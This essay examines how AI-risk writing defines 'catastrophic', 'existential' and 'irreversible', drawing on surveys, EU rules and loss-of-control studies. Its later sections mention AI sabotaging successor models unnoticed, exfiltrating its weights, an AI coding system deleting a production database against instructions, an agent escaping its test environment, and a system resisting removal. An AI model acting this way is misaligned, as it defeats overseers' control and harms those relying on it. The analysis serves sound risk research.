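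The accumulative hypothesis is a useful test for any definition that requires a single event. Suppose AI-driven fraud, propaganda and unemployment weaken a country for ten years, and then a storm cuts off the power for a week and the state collapses. Under SB 53's "single incident" rule, only the storm is large enough to count, and no AI model was involved in it. Bostrom's definition works better here because it describes the loss without specifying how many events must cause it.

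Ord could reply that the story still has a decisive moment, the day recovery became impossible. But nobody living through it would recognise that day, so a definition that depends on it would be little use as a warning. Kasirzadeh's view is also closer to Ord's than the names of the two hypotheses suggest, since her accumulative path ends with a triggering event. A harder case for both would be a decline with no trigger, in which people lose a little influence over their institutions each year until they can't get it back.

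She argues that the accumulative view could reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with those who worry about surveillance or misinformation, because today's harms might be early parts of a later catastrophe. But "existential" then begins to cover harms that are modest on their own. To keep it from covering all of them, someone would have to specify how much accumulated damage is critical, which she leaves to others.

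### A mathematical definition

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by collecting rewards. Theorists in this field usually measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. That measure can't identify a catastrophe, because an agent may fall far short and still do a great deal of good. The worst possible result is no better as a reference point, because it is what a capable enemy would aim for, whereas the common fear is of a system that ruins human affairs as a by-product of pursuing some unrelated goal.

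They use two other reference points. Baseline value, *V*∅, is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, *V*⊥, is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. To make this exact, the definition takes the course of events that the shortest computer program can describe, such as one in which the world is in a random state at every moment. An agent's performance *V* is then catastrophic to degree *η* if

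*V* ≤ *η* × *V*⊥ + (1 − *η*) × *V*∅

where *η* is a number between 0 and 1. It represents the share of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent has destroyed.

In their worked example, the world is a 48-by-48 grid with a marker on one square. People want the marker near one square and away from another. They have already moved it fairly close to the good square, and without the agent they would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the good starting position and 3.7 the improvement still to come. A marker that moves without regard to what people want does as much harm as good on average, so the orthogonal value is 0.

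If a designer sets *η* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9. An agent with a performance of 7 has destroyed about a tenth of the baseline value. It has done harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase, but its performance is above the threshold, so the harm isn't catastrophic by the designer's standard. The harm done by an agent with a performance of 3 would be catastrophic. Nearly half of the baseline value in this example is future progress, so the definition, unlike a death toll, counts lost prospects as well as present damage. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also count both.

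Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would consider a marker's path across a grid a disaster, so they turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A random arrangement of a billion blocks will almost certainly contain no houses or parks, so someone who had spent years building a city would lose all of it at the orthogonal value. This is still better than the worst case, which might be a city of giant spiders for a player with a phobia. The argument is informal, and they admit that a contrived programming language could make a good city the simplest thing to describe.

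The definition adds up value over time, so it can cover a gradual loss as well as a sudden one. How much a gradual loss counts depends on the discount applied to later rewards. In the grid example, each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so a loss 50 steps away has about half a per cent of the weight of the same loss now.

The definition also uses averages, which can hide the kind of risk that worries people most. In another world with the same two reference values, 7.8 and 0, an agent might achieve 20 nine times in ten and −100 once in ten. Its average is 8, slightly better than having no agent, so the definition doesn't classify its performance as catastrophic to any degree, despite the one-in-ten chance of −100. Somebody also still has to choose *η*, which is in effect a severity threshold.

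### What 272 experts meant by "catastrophic"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be by 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

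For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five grades of harm. The scale describes each grade under ten headings, three of which appear here:

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
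| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

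In a "business as usual" scenario, where nobody takes new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking. Cyberattacks and weapons came next at 21.0 per cent. In a second scenario, where governments and companies make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 per cent, and five risks remained above 10 per cent.

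The top grade of this scale is far above SB 53's thresholds, which fall in different grades. Fifty-one deaths would be "substantial", the middle grade, while $1 billion in losses would be "severe". An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody could be catastrophic under SB 53 and "minor" in the Delphi study.

The 21.5 per cent covers any outcome that meets at least one of the ten descriptions of the "catastrophic" grade, so it isn't the chance of a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology behind the study, explains on the project's website that experts were to use the highest grade that any type of harm reached. The money threshold of $100 billion is easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths, since it equals only $100,000 for each of those deaths. A pandemic that cost as much per death as COVID-19 did would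 pass $100 billion after killing roughly 100,000 people. The published percentages don't separate the types of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5 per cent comes from deaths.

Some of the other descriptions are even easier to meet. The example of an infrastructure catastrophe is "multiple countries without power". Most of Spain and Portugal lost power for much of the day on 28 April 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI, and hardly anyone would consider that as bad as a million deaths. One description of a privacy catastrophe is a "total surveillance state", which could apply to a single country.

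Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions at one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. In a pilot test, the financial threshold for "catastrophic" was $10 billion, until participants pointed out that some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. Raising it to $100 billion fixed this but left a gap in the scale, so that a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

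They are equally cautious about the 10 per cent line, which they describe as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across it. The figure for false information was 12.8 per cent, with an interval from 8.9 to 18.1, so a different sample of experts might also have put that risk below the line.

A reader also can't combine the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability. They note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If a single disaster would fall under all 18 risks, the overall chance could be as low as the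 highest individual figure, 21.5 per cent.

The format of the question may have raised the numbers. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among several boxes tend towards equal shares, which with five boxes would be 20 per cent each. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts gave different figures for different risks, and another survey with five boxes, described below, produced a much lower figure for its worst box.

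### Why a forecasting tournament gave far lower numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The lower figure is the superforecasters' median and the higher is the AI specialists'. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the specialists' estimate and about 2,000 times the superforecasters'.

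Saeri and colleagues point out that their own definition was more lenient, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The tournament also asked the same people about extinction, which takes about ten times as many deaths. For the period to 2100, the AI specialists' median was 12 per cent for a catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. A tenfold increase in deaths thus divided the specialists' probability by 4 and the superforecasters' by about 5.6. Suppose that probability changes at the same rate all the way down from 800 million deaths to 1 million:

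P(1 million) = P(800 million) × 800^*a*

where *a* is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.60, for the specialists and log₁₀ 5.6, or about 0.75, for the superforecasters. The multiplier is then about 56 for the specialists, which turns 0.35 per cent into roughly 20 per cent. For the superforecasters it is about 150, which turns 0.01 per cent into 1.5 per cent.

On these assumptions, the difference in death tolls could explain nearly all of the gap between the Delphi panel and the tournament's AI specialists. The superforecasters' estimate would still be lower by a factor of about 14. The calculation is crude, because extinction may differ in kind from a very large disaster, and a rate taken from forecasts for 2100 may not hold for 2030. But it shows that two groups could hold similar views about AI and still report numbers 60 times apart.

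Several other differences complicate the comparison. The Delphi definition also includes money and intangible harms, which should widen the gap. The Delphi figures are means, while the tournament's are medians, and a few very high answers can pull a mean well above a median. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants based their forecasts on much weaker systems. But the tournament covered any catastrophe from AI, while the 21.5 per cent is for a single category of risk, which should narrow the gap.

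Saeri and colleagues also report that their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. The platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousandth of theirs and its financial threshold is twice theirs, so the agreement is hard to interpret.

### Four ways of asking about extinction

A definition can also fail to have the effect that logic requires. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI specialists, asked researchers about extinction in several ways in 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results, with no respondent seeing more than one of the first three wordings in this table:

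| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction, if machines reach human level | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

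Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. People might, for instance, use a fully obedient system to build a weapon that kills everyone. The question about control therefore describes a narrower set of events, which can't be more probable than the set in the general question. Yet researchers' median and mean estimates were both higher for the question about control. With samples of this size, the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The 2022 survey had found the same pattern in much smaller samples, with means of 15.7 per cent for the general question and 20.5 per cent for the one about control. The estimates are probably higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

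The question about an "extremely bad" impact shows a similar reversal. Its mean was the lowest of the four, even though its category is at least as broad as extinction. Researchers answering it also had to assume that machines would reach human level, which should if anything raise the probability. They had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, so they may have been more conscious of the good ones. The time limit lowered the mean, as expected, but only by 1.8 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance, and it left the median unchanged.

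Other features of a question can affect answers far more than its definition does. Grace and colleagues cite research, connected with the forecasting tournament, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers, who use numbers daily, may be less affected by how a question is asked, but nobody had tested this on the survey's respondents.

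People can give very different answers even when the definition is nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the first wording in the table. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median. The definition can explain very little of this gap. People who attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI systems had improved considerably. They also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led some of them to imagine AI development without restraint.

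Researchers disagree just as widely among themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that their answers to the first wording ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Some of that spread may come from the phrase "severe disempowerment", which one reader could take to mean enslavement and another the loss of most political influence. But different readings can't make both 0 and 100 per cent reasonable answers to a question about extinction, so most of the disagreement must be about AI itself, or about how to express a vague worry as a probability.

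### Nuclear war as a yardstick

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They used no numbers in their question about catastrophe. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent of respondents agreed.

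A comparison with a familiar disaster is easier to picture than a figure such as 800 million deaths, but it is not much more exact. The immediate effects of an all-out nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions, but Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that more than five billion could die after a war between the United States and Russia, most of them from famine. Respondents could therefore have taken the question to mean something close to the tournament's catastrophe or the death of most of humanity. Some respondents objected to the comparison and would have agreed with a milder wording, so 36 per cent probably understates how many were seriously worried.

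The similarity between this figure and one from AI Impacts is a coincidence, though news reports could easily compare the two. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. In the nuclear question, "plausible" has no fixed probability, so someone who agreed might have been thinking of 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The question was also limited to this century and to decisions made by AI systems, which would seem to exclude a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus. The 36 per cent is the share of respondents who agreed, and it cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe under any definition.

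## "Irreversible"

Permanence separates an existential catastrophe from other disasters, so a warning about one depends more on the word "irreversible" than on any death toll. But people also call bankruptcies, oil spills and deleted files irreversible. They can mean at least five things by it:

- Nobody could undo the change, however much they spent and however long they took. Burning the only copy of a manuscript is an example.
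- Nobody will undo it within a stated time. An oak wood may grow back after felling, but not within the lifetime of the person who felled it.
- Undoing it would cost too much. A city could move a motorway that it built in the wrong place, but few cities would pay for it.
- The thing lost has no substitute. A family whose house burns down can buy another, but not the one in which the children grew up.
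- The change takes away choices that people would otherwise have had later. A farmer who sells a field to a housebuilder can't decide next year to plant it.

One event can fit several of these descriptions or only one. For example, the city could still move its motorway, and the burnt manuscript may have been a draft nobody wanted.

*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) found a similar mixture in writing on sustainable development and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against serious harm. It distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what kinds of thing each applies to and whether it only describes them or also judges them. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible means that the two will not separate again, and can say so without judging whether that is bad. A doctor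 who calls blindness irreversible means that no treatment will restore sight, and the word "restore" implies that sight is the proper state. An economist may call the building of a tunnel irreversible because the owner could never sell it for what it cost. A warning of irreversible harm from AI can sound as certain as the physicist's claim while being much closer in meaning to the economist's.

The current glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that timescale. The loss of a glacier that would need 500 years to re-form is therefore irreversible for a planner who looks ahead to 2100, but perhaps not for a geologist. The panel's 2013 glossary instead defined damage as irreversible if natural recovery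 would take much longer than the damage took to occur. Both definitions consider only natural recovery, which makes sense for glaciers. Hospitals and elections recover because people repair them, so either definition would need to include human repair before it could be applied to harm from AI.

Most environmental scientists who use the word "irreversible" don't define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened 996 articles and found 91 that made substantive use of "irreversible" or "reversible", of which 74.7 per cent gave no definition. Just over half tied the word to decades, centuries or millennia, but others wrote vaguely of "human timescales" or only implied that a change was permanent. Scientists also applied the word to different things, including a change, its effects and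 the state that follows. For example, a flood may end within days but leave salt in the soil that ruins fields for years.

Buhr and colleagues distinguish relative irreversibility, where reversal would take too long to matter to people, from categorical irreversibility, where reversal is impossible. Their examples of the categorical sense are extinction, total collapse and severe water pollution. Pollution seems out of place, since fish have returned to the Thames, which biologists declared dead in 1957. They also report that two influential studies of climate tipping points separate a "political time horizon" of decades from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that lasts 300 years is irreversible on the political horizon but temporary on the ethical one.

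### The objection that everything is irreversible

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that because time is linear, every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, nobody can use that oil during those five years. Environmentalists object that drilling does irreversible damage, but the oil company can reply that delay does too.

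To answer the objection, a speaker has to specify which good was lost, how long people have to restore it and how much they would pay to do so. Jones has lost the afternoon, but if the good is finished work, he can do the work tomorrow. If the good is Alaska's total energy supply over fifty years, most of it is recoverable, because the delayed oil is still in the ground. A wilderness might not recover from drilling in that time. The two sides can compare these losses once they use the same period and state which goods they care about.

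This can be put more exactly. Let *G* be the good, *T* the time allowed and *K* the highest acceptable cost. Then

a loss of *G* is irreversible if the cheapest way to restore *G* within *T* costs more than *K*

If *T* and *K* have no upper limit, only losses that nobody could ever undo count as irreversible, which is the strict sense of the word. Whether a loss has a substitute depends on how narrowly the speaker describes *G*. An insurer can replace "a car" but not "the car my father drove". Speakers can abuse this freedom, because any loss is irreversible if *G* is narrow enough and *T* is short enough, but listeners can then see these choices and dispute them.

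*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) argues that a loss can be irreparable even when something can be done about it, either because the remedy is not enough or because outsiders can never know whether it is. For example, a court may award money to a village that has lost its burial ground without being able to tell whether any sum would make up for the loss.

Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm come from different fields. Environmental economists hold that when information is missing, it is worth paying to keep a choice open until more arrives. This supports an "irreversibility premium", meaning extra spending on precautions. Environmental ethicists care about losses that differ in kind from others, such as the extinction of a species. Sunstein calls the goods lost incommensurable, meaning qualitatively distinctive rather than infinitely valuable. The ethicists'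 conception doesn't imply a particular policy, but it requires people to think about a loss in its own terms and not only as a sum of money.

### When irreversibility is a reason to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone deciding whether to develop a natural area should count the loss of future choices as a cost, even if they are not averse to risk.

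Suppose that a government can drain a marsh for farmland this year, or leave it alone and decide next year. By then a survey will have established whether the marsh protects nearby towns from floods, which is as likely as not. All amounts are in millions of dollars and compare draining the marsh with never touching it. Farming earns 10 in the first year. If the marsh turns out to be useless against floods, the farmland brings a further 40. If the marsh was protecting the towns, draining it leads to a loss of 50. The average results are:

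Drain now: 10 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 50 = 5

Wait for the survey: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20

Draining the marsh now has an expected profit of 5, but waiting for the survey is worth 20. An official who compares draining now only with never draining would make the mistake of draining it. A government that waits gives up the first year's income but drains the marsh only if the survey finds that it is safe. Without a survey, waiting would be worth nothing, because draining next year would lose 5 on average and the government would leave the marsh alone. The survey therefore adds 20, but only if the government has not already drained the marsh. This gain from keeping the choice open is the option value.

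Both plans earn the same 40 if the news is good. They differ only in the first year's income, *b*, and in the loss, *L*, which strikes with probability *q* if the government has already drained the marsh. Waiting is therefore better when

*q* × *L* > *b*

In the example, 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is more than 10. If the government could avoid the loss by flooding the marsh again at a cost *R* lower than *L*, *R* would replace *L*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

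| Assumption | Drain now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 20 | Wait |
| First year earns 30 instead of 10 | 25 | 20 | Drain now |
| Chance of the loss is 10 per cent instead of 50 | 41 | 36 | Drain now |
| No survey takes place | 5 | 0 | Drain now |
| Restoring the marsh for 8 prevents the loss | 26 | 20 | Drain now |

The damage is reversible only in the last row. In the three rows above it, draining is still permanent but is the better choice because delay costs too much, the loss is too unlikely, or the government would learn nothing by waiting. So "it can't be undone" is not enough to justify delay. The speaker also has to show that the possible loss is large enough and that useful information is coming.

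Option value is sometimes a reason to act early. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that postpones emissions cuts while it studies the problem can't undo the effects of the delay. Sunstein calls the appropriate attitude "act, then learn". Acting and waiting can also both cause permanent losses, and the calculation then has to include both. A company that holds back a medical AI system for a year to test it may prevent errors, but if the system works, some patients will have died because they didn't have it.

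### Wordings in European rules and company policy

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other chairs of expert working groups drafted in 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats being "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one of the characteristics that contribute to a "systemic" risk. This covers changes that are "permanently irreversible" or that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to put right. Human extinction could qualify, and so could a cyberattack that forced a country to spend ten years replacing its electricity meters.

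The Code therefore combines impossibility, delay and cost, which its heading makes clearer than the single word "irreversible" would have. "Extraordinary" is vague, but this matters little because difficulty of reversal is only a contributing characteristic of a systemic risk. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU's market and has effects that can spread at scale. A risk can thus be systemic even if everyone expects a full recovery.

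The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this phrase covers almost nothing, because a disruption ends when service resumes. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was serious, but the grid was working again by the next day. For the phrase to be useful, a regulator would have to apply "irreversible" to physical damage, such as wrecked turbines, or to disruptions that last longer than some period the definition doesn't state.

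The word "and" narrows the phrase further, because under the AI Act a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. By contrast, the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement of environmental principles that Sunstein quotes, concerns threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so either quality is enough. The Act also requires the provider to report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, compared with up to 15 days for most serious incidents. Engineers may need weeks to find out whether damage is permanent, so a provider that waits for certainty could miss the deadline.

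Anthropic uses "irreversible" in another sense in its Responsible Scaling Policy's recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of certain AI systems show that their models cannot carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". The concern is mainly that models working inside AI companies might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Staff who discover the interference can usually discard the affected model and train another from a clean copy, but an undetected flaw may pass into later models.

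The equation holds only "generally", in the policy's wording. Staff might notice within minutes that a model has sent its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to servers abroad, and still be unable to get every copy back. They might also overlook a hidden flaw for two years and then remove it in an afternoon. "Unnoticed" therefore needs a time limit as much as "irreversible" does. Because the policy addresses the odds of a later catastrophe, sabotage could be irreversible even if the catastrophe never happened.

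### Whether people can regain control

Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether the loss has to last. The Code describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't mention whether they could recover that ability. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

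An example in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the added condition matters. An AI coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. On a literal reading of the Code, this was a loss of control because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but it falls outside the Report's definition because regaining control was simple. Similarly, an AI agent that broke out of its test environment and spent three days on other people's servers before engineers shut it down would meet the Code's wording but probably not the Report's.

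Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code intended such a broad reading. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and one deleted database has no significant impact on the EU's market. Their interpretation is sensible, but it narrows the meaning by the size of the harm and does not require the loss to be permanent.

One difficulty with the Report's condition is that "no clear path" to regaining control describes what people know at the time. Stix and colleagues discuss a published scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. The system resists removal, but people eventually take the affected machines offline and recover slowly. No path to regaining control was clear during the crisis, but in hindsight there was one, so whether the scenario counts as loss of control depends on when someone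 applies the definition.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition of the Report, among other sources, for the idea of AI systems operating outside human control, and argues that such definitions rarely explain what control is. It treats control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control comes in levels, and one group can have it while another does not. If a company shuts down a rogue trading program, its engineers regain control of the software, but a pensioner whose savings vanished may have permanently lost control of her retirement. A claim that control is permanently lost should therefore specify who has lost it and over what.

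#### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing further damage and stopping the harmful process it has already started. For instance, shutting down a model that helped to release a virus would stop the model but not the epidemic.

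In this scheme, persistence is different from irreversibility, because interrupting a harm prevents further damage without undoing the damage already done. A cyberattack that lasts ten minutes but erases the only record of who owns which land has low persistence and permanent effects. An AI system that keeps cutting a city's power for six months is highly persistent, yet electricians might repair everything within weeks of the system's removal.

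To place scenarios on the axes, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The researchers turned each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, damage of $550 trillion scores 100, and a tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The scenarios range from $30 billion in damage, which scores about 71, to the maximum. The researchers call anything below $1.4 billion, a score of 62, a "deviation". They adapted that threshold from a US government assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost. The other four, all about human extinction, count as "strict" loss of control.

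Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of damage for both axes of the graph, so every scenario lands on the diagonal, and neither the ten-minute attack on the land registry nor the six-month power cuts could appear in the right place. They acknowledge that they found little in the literature to help them measure persistence, and they invite others to improve the method. They also describe "strict" loss of control as harm from which society could never recover, which goes beyond their definition of persistence. The three categories are still useful for separating a deleted database from a disaster, but the graph isn't evidence about how reversible any scenario would be.

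### Catastrophe multiplied by permanence

The probability of an existential catastrophe can be split into two factors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the risk that runs through a catastrophe as

P(*E* and *C*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*)

*C* is a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. *E* is any of three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or the loss of people's influence over their future. *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened, so 1 − *Q* is the probability that it leads to *E*. The equation follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers into it.

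Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe this century is 4 per cent and the chance that it ends in permanent loss is 5 per cent. The existential risk by this route is then 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the chance of permanent loss at 20 per cent gets the same answer, but the two would probably want different policies. The first sees most of the danger in the catastrophe itself, while the second has more reason to invest in seed stores, backup records and other aids to recovery.

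The definition of "catastrophe" affects both the probability of a catastrophe and the chance that it causes permanent loss. If the word covered every incident with more than 50 casualties, as in California's law, the probability of at least one might be 80 per cent, and the chance of permanent loss given a catastrophe would have to fall to 0.25 per cent to keep the product at 0.2 per cent. Multiplying figures from two sources that define the word differently could therefore give a result that is wrong by a large factor.

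The formula leaves out permanent losses that happen without any catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki include these as a separate term:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

If the gradual route had a probability of 0.3 per cent, the total in the example would be 0.5 per cent, and counting only catastrophes would leave out more than half of it.

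The share of catastrophes that end in permanent loss can also rise while the overall risk of permanent loss falls. Suppose 40 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 2 of those 40 end in permanent loss. A new safety measure prevents 30 of the catastrophes, including one of the permanent ones. Among the 10 that remain, the share ending in permanent loss has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the overall risk of permanent loss has halved from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. A headline that AI disasters had become "twice as likely to be irreversible" would be accurate, but it could badly mislead readers into thinking the overall risk had risen.

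Permanence is also harder to establish than damage. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. If researchers have measured whether societies recover within 50 years, they should report exactly that. A claim about permanent loss needs a further argument for why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

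### Four cases

Which of the five senses of "irreversible" apply depends on the harm. The table applies them to a single death, the release of an open-weight AI model, the extinction of a species and a lasting concentration of power. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download and run.

| | Impossible to undo | Not undone in 50 years | Too costly to undo | No substitute | Fewer future choices |
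|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Yes | Yes | No price would suffice | Yes | All of the victim's |
| Open-weight release | In practice, for the copies | Copies may survive; effects may fade | Yes, for the copies | Usually not relevant | Yes, for the developer |
| Species extinction | Yes, with present methods | Very probably | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting concentration of power | Not obviously | Depends on the regime | Possibly | For lost lives and years | Yes, for nearly everyone |

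Death is irreversible, so if a single death were enough, every fatal accident would count as an irreversible harm and the word would add nothing to "fatal". People who warn of irreversible harm from AI presumably mean that a society or a species couldn't recover, and they should say so.

Ranking types of harm by irreversibility can hide differences within each type. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) orders 11 types from most to least irreversible, with environmental harm first and financial harm last. It places damage to infrastructure above physical and medical harm, partly because a collapsing bridge can kill people. But a death is equally permanent in either category, and some physical harms, such as a broken wrist, heal. The paper also separates irreversibility from duration, which is more helpful. A court could end a wrongful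 prison sentence on any day, even if nobody does so for 20 years. Publishing a secret is irreversible even if the secret stops mattering within a week.

An open-weight release permanently removes the developer's choice to withdraw or replace the model, even if the harm that follows is temporary. The developer can delete the download page, but it can't recall copies from thousands of private computers or force their owners to install a safer version. The harm may be temporary if defenders repair the weaknesses that the model helped attackers find, or permanent if somebody uses the model to kill. The Code includes release strategies among the possible sources of systemic risk, which is consistent with treating the release as separate from the harm it may cause.

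Even an irreversible model release can be the right decision. As in the marsh example, waiting preserves both choices, because the developer can still release the model next year. Keeping both choices is worth the delay if further tests are likely to reveal a serious danger. It is worth much less if a rival has already published a model with the same abilities, because then most of the loss will happen anyway.

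Extinction is Sunstein's main example of a loss that is different in kind. Even for extinction, whether the loss is impossible to reverse depends on the good in question. In 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Many outside biologists replied that the animals were grey wolves with a few edited genes. If the good is a large pale wolf, the company may have restored it, but nobody has restored the lineage that died out, with its genes and its place among other species.

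A lasting concentration of power is the hardest of the four to assess, and probably the one for which "irreversible" matters most. Suppose a small group used AI to take over a government and keep everyone else out of power. No law of nature would prevent people from removing it, and many past dictatorships have fallen. Sienicki and Sienicki call such a loss permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Someone who claims that AI could bring this about has to explain why the regime wouldn't end as earlier ones did, when soldiers refused orders, workers went on strike or rulers died. If machines did the work of the soldiers and workers, the first two might no longer be possible. This would make a long dictatorship more plausible, but it wouldn't show that the dictatorship could never end.

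## "Rapid", "imminent" and "accelerating"

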